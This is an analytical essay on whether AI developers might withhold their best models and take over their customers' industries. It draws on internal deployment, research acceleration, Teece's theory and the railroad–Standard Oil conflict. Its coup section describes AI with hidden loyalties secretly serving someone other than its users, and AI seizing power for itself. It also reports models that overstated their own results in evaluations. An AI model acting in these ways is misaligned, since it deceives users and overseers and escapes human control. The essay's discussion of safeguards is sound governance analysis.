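Boulton and Watt knew how to design steam engines, but they could not have run Britain's cotton mills. A mill also needed people who could spin, buy cotton and sell yarn, which an engine could not do. An AI company's product does work that people do, so the company might take over much of its customers' business instead of selling to them. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies.

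### From selling labour to a growing lead

The argument has three steps. An AI company that enters an industry can use its models for work it would otherwise have to hire people to do. It can keep its best model for itself and leave the other firms in that industry with a weaker one. If the best model also speeds up AI research, the company's lead over other developers grows, and the next industry is easier to enter.

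Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client pays a law firm $100 for a piece of work. The firm spends $10 on an AI company's hosted model and $75 on everything else, and keeps $15. Running the model costs the AI company $6, so it earns $4. If the AI company did the legal work itself, it would earn more than $4 as long as its other costs were below $90. It could therefore be less efficient than the law firm, with other costs higher by almost the firm's entire $15 profit, and still gain by taking the client.

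The law firm could respond by cutting its price to $85, which would leave it with no profit. The AI company would then gain only if its other costs were below $75, so it would have to be the better law firm. One way to achieve this is to use a better model that the law firm cannot buy.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to start keeping models back, first using their most advanced systems to automate the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour they employ. They thought companies may then offer less to outsiders and might never release some systems.

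Secrecy matters most for research. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a rival when its new model doubles the speed of its own research. If it keeps the model to itself, it makes as much progress in the next year as it would have made in 24 months at the old rate, while the rival makes only 12 months' worth. If it sells the model and the rival's research doubles in speed too, the gap does not grow.

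| | Gap in progress, in months at the old rate | Time by which the rival trails |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 months |
| A year later, if only the leader speeds up | 16 | 8 months |
| A year later, if both speed up | 4 | 2 months |

A company that sells its best model therefore gives up part of the advantage that the third step depends on.

### How AI companies used their models in 2026

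In 2026, AI companies used models that the public could not. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). A developer always has its next model before its customers do, so these cases do not prove that companies withhold models as a strategy. Delaying releases for months or years would be better evidence.

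OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, according to company figures reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026), which quotes this definition, points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result.

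OpenAI's later figures are more modest and more useful. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, compared with 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users.

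METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR has criticised Anthropic's claims before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey it cited was too small and too coarse.

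More output does not always mean faster research. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and of other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they finish. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built a model around this kind of bottleneck to estimate how much Anthropic's extra code speeds up research. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the model's assumptions and conclusion.

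There is less evidence that AI companies are replacing their customers. Catalini reports that they are expanding into finance, health, law, design and accounting to win more business. Selling software to law firms puts them in competition with companies such as Legion LegalTech, which built software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, but not with the law firms for clients. Catalini attributes the AI companies' interest in medicine to patents, which can turn a small lead into a lasting right to exclude others.

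### Revenue, debts and unfinished skills

AI companies still depend heavily on selling. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, 2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

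Customers also fund the research that might make some of them unnecessary to AI companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies use revenue to buy more computing power, which they use to build better models, which bring in more revenue. A company that stopped selling would break this cycle unless it had another source of money.

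Researchers' own use of agents has so far taken little computing power away from customers. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million worth in a working year of 250 days, which is what Anthropic earned from customers in little more than three days. This estimate excludes the much larger amount of computing power used for experiments and training.

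These figures show that an AI company needs revenue, but not that it needs any particular customers. A law firm's client can pay the AI company as easily as the law firm can. Heavy spending commitments may even push the company to take over the most profitable work of the firms it supplies.

For now, the models' weaknesses limit what AI companies can do with them more than the companies' finances do. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The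 researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

Models have also struggled with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

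A company that tried to run a law firm with these models alone would probably fail. But Epoch AI tested models that customers can use, and a developer may have better ones it hasn't released. OpenAI's success rate on short research tasks doubled in seven months, so results from late 2026 are a poor guide to what a company could do in 2028.

### Complementary assets

The economist David Teece developed a theory of why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions. His *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, begins with the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and introduced in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead, and in the eighth year it left the business to companies that had entered later.

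Part of Teece's explanation is how easily others can copy an invention. The formula for Coca-Cola is easy to protect, but protecting a mathematical method that anyone can read about is almost impossible. The other part is complementary assets, which are whatever else an inventor needs to make money from the invention, such as factories, marketing and after-sales support.

Some of these assets are generic. A factory can make running shoes with mostly ordinary equipment, so a shoe designer can easily hire one. Others are specialised, meaning that the asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on the asset. When Mazda introduced cars with rotary engines, it needed repair shops equipped for them, and those shops were of little use without Mazda's cars.

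If a product is hard to copy, its inventor has time to build or buy the assets they lack. If it is easy to copy, rivals enter and, once the market has settled on a standard design, compete on price. The profits then tend to go to whoever owns the scarce specialised assets. Pioneers of general-purpose technologies are an extreme case. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) finds that they can typically capture "only a tiny fraction of the value".

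Catalini uses this theory to reject the idea that one AI company could absorb the economy. The investor Gavin Baker had attributed to Dario Amodei the view that Anthropic might one day be the only private company left. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, flatly denied it, while Amodei responded without directly addressing it. Catalini argues that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so most of the value will go to whoever owns the things that stay scarce, including chips, data centres, access to customers and the information a firm gains from its own work.

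A hospital, for example, learns which treatments helped which patients. Catalini expects that if it keeps those records private and uses them to adapt an open-weight model, it will match or beat the best hosted models on its own tasks at lower cost. Few customers had taken this route by early 2026. MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* (2026) reports that closed models handled nearly 80 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, although open ones were cheaper. OpenRouter does not count models that firms run on their own servers, so the figure somewhat understates the use of open models.

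Other economists have used the same theory to predict a concentrated industry. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj judged that secrecy and craft knowledge made leading models fairly hard to copy. They also thought that large technology companies controlled the assets a developer needs, including computing power, private training data and information gained from having many users. They expected newcomers to build applications on the large companies' models.

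Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute this kind of forecast in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Training the best model is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Developers also now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with answers that a computer can check, so having many users matters less. This is a good argument about prices in a market where followers keep pace. It is weaker if the leader's research speeds up in private, because a six-month lag could then mean a much larger gap in ability.

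Catalini and Azoulay's group could both be right, since a few companies might supply the models while most of the value goes to the firms that use them. But both apply a theory in which complementary assets are slow or expensive for an inventor to acquire. In the 1970s, an inventor without a sales force had to recruit and train one. Marketing, customer support and much professional expertise are forms of labour, and an AI company might supply them by running more copies of its model.

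Other assets would be harder to produce this way. Running more copies of a model does not give a company a hospital building, a licence to practise medicine, the trust of patients, or records that a hospital refuses to share. Under Teece's theory, a hospital is therefore better protected than a company that writes marketing copy.

### The Pennsylvania Railroad's venture into oil refining

Catalini cites the Pennsylvania Railroad, which Standard Oil defeated in 1877, as an example of a supplier that failed to take over its customers' business. Observatory's *Strengthening the Foundations* reproduces the journalist Ida Tarbell's chapter on the conflict. Tarbell was hostile to Standard but quotes testimony from both sides.

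The railroad's affiliate, the Empire Transportation Company, ran about 500 miles of pipeline and 1,000 tank cars. Its head, Joseph Potts, feared that Rockefeller would become the only large shipper of oil and could then remove his freight whenever he liked. Empire took a stake in two refineries in 1876 to keep some traffic that Rockefeller did not control. The refineries could process at most 4,000 barrels a day. Rockefeller objected that a carrier with its own refineries would favor them over his.

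When Rockefeller took his freight away, the Pennsylvania Railroad lost about 65 percent of its oil traffic. Two rival railroads, the Erie and the New York Central, supported Standard Oil and cut their rates. One of the Pennsylvania's vice-presidents recalled that during the price war it once carried oil to New York at a rate of minus eight cents. The strike that summer cost the railroad millions of dollars, and its managers gave up in August.

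On 17 October 1877, Empire's shareholders accepted $3.4 million from Standard. The pipelines accounted for about $1.1 million of this and the refineries for $500,000. The Pennsylvania's managers later told independent refiners that they could not have Standard's rate even if they shipped as much oil.

One important similarity with AI is that customers have a reason to leave a supplier that competes with them, because they expect it to favour its own business. A company that sells legal software built on Claude has the same worry about Anthropic that Rockefeller had about Empire.

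But few customers of an AI company could fight as Rockefeller did. Standard accounted for most of the railroad's oil traffic, whereas a law firm that leaves Anthropic takes away a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue. Standard also had alternatives about as good, because two other railroads wanted its oil and its allies controlled about 40 percent of the pipelines. An AI customer has such alternatives only for tasks that other developers' models can do equally well.

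The products also differ, because an AI model may be able to do the central work of the customer's business, while trains cannot refine oil. Empire had to buy refineries and find buyers for their output. Luck mattered too, since Empire was increasingly succeeding in replacing Standard's traffic before the strike. The case shows that owning an essential service does not guarantee success in a customer's industry, but it provides little evidence about a service that can do the customer's work.

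### Exclusive access and loyal AI workers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if a company or government could replace workers with AI, it might also be able to replace the people whose cooperation it needs to hold power. Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom may refuse to help. AI systems that did those jobs could obey a few leaders, who would no longer have to persuade anyone.

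Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this could happen, and a coup might combine them:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a company's leader replaces staff with AI systems that openly answer to that person.
- **Hidden loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve their official users but secretly serve someone else.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development, hacking or persuasion.

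Exclusive access connects this argument to the economic one, because a developer that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to pull further ahead would have such access even if it only meant to make money. Stix and colleagues warn that rapid, unseen progress inside a company could let it accumulate power without any outside check.

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* cites an estimated 10 percent chance of such coups over 30 years, or about 0.35 percent a year if spread evenly. The estimate is a judgement, since nothing comparable has ever happened, but even a much lower one would justify precautions.

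One objection is that a company with a better model still has no army. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to stop Anthropic from offering two models, and Catalini expects governments to respond to a company that becomes too powerful with compulsory access or nationalisation. These limits make a coup by a company alone less likely, but they do not protect against a head of government who already commands the security forces and could also take control of the company's models.

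Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. If they take as long to adopt AI as Ding and Dafoe found they took to adopt electricity, they will still depend for decades on human soldiers, who can refuse orders. That would delay a coup that relied on AI soldiers, but it would matter less to a group that used AI for hacking or strategic advice.

A third objection is that the plotters might not be able to control their own AI. A system capable of taking over a country might keep power for itself. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one more dangerous for everyone else. The plotters would have replaced the people around them, so few humans would be left to check what the AI was doing.

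### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. They also want governments to buy AI for their armed forces from several suppliers, so that no single developer could compromise all of it.

Models that put the law above their users' orders have drawbacks. Someone has to decide what the law means when officials disagree, and a leader who controls the legislature can change the law. The law may also be out of date, as Amodei argued about surveillance law in his dispute with the Department of War. A government might see a model's refusals as a supplier's attempt to limit the government's lawful choices, as the Department saw Anthropic's two bans.

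For models that stay inside a company, Stix and colleagues propose written rules on who may use them and for what, a team and a board to oversee that use, and confidential reports to government on what the models can do. Laws on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals set a precedent by restricting what a laboratory does before it sells anything. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. Regulators might therefore be able to act without new laws, although companies would probably contest that reading in court.

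Some people inside AI companies want rules too. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain because a company that pauses while others continue may lose its lead.

Wider access would directly reduce the danger of exclusive access. Konwinski proposes a public research centre with enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI, though he concedes it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Davidson and his co-authors suggest sharing powerful models with several independent groups, such as other parts of government and outside researchers, so that no one group has them to itself.

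This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview. Limiting access to a dangerous model protects the public from criminals but makes it more dependent on whoever has the model. Project Glasswing was a compromise. It let others learn what the model could do, but Anthropic chose all of them.
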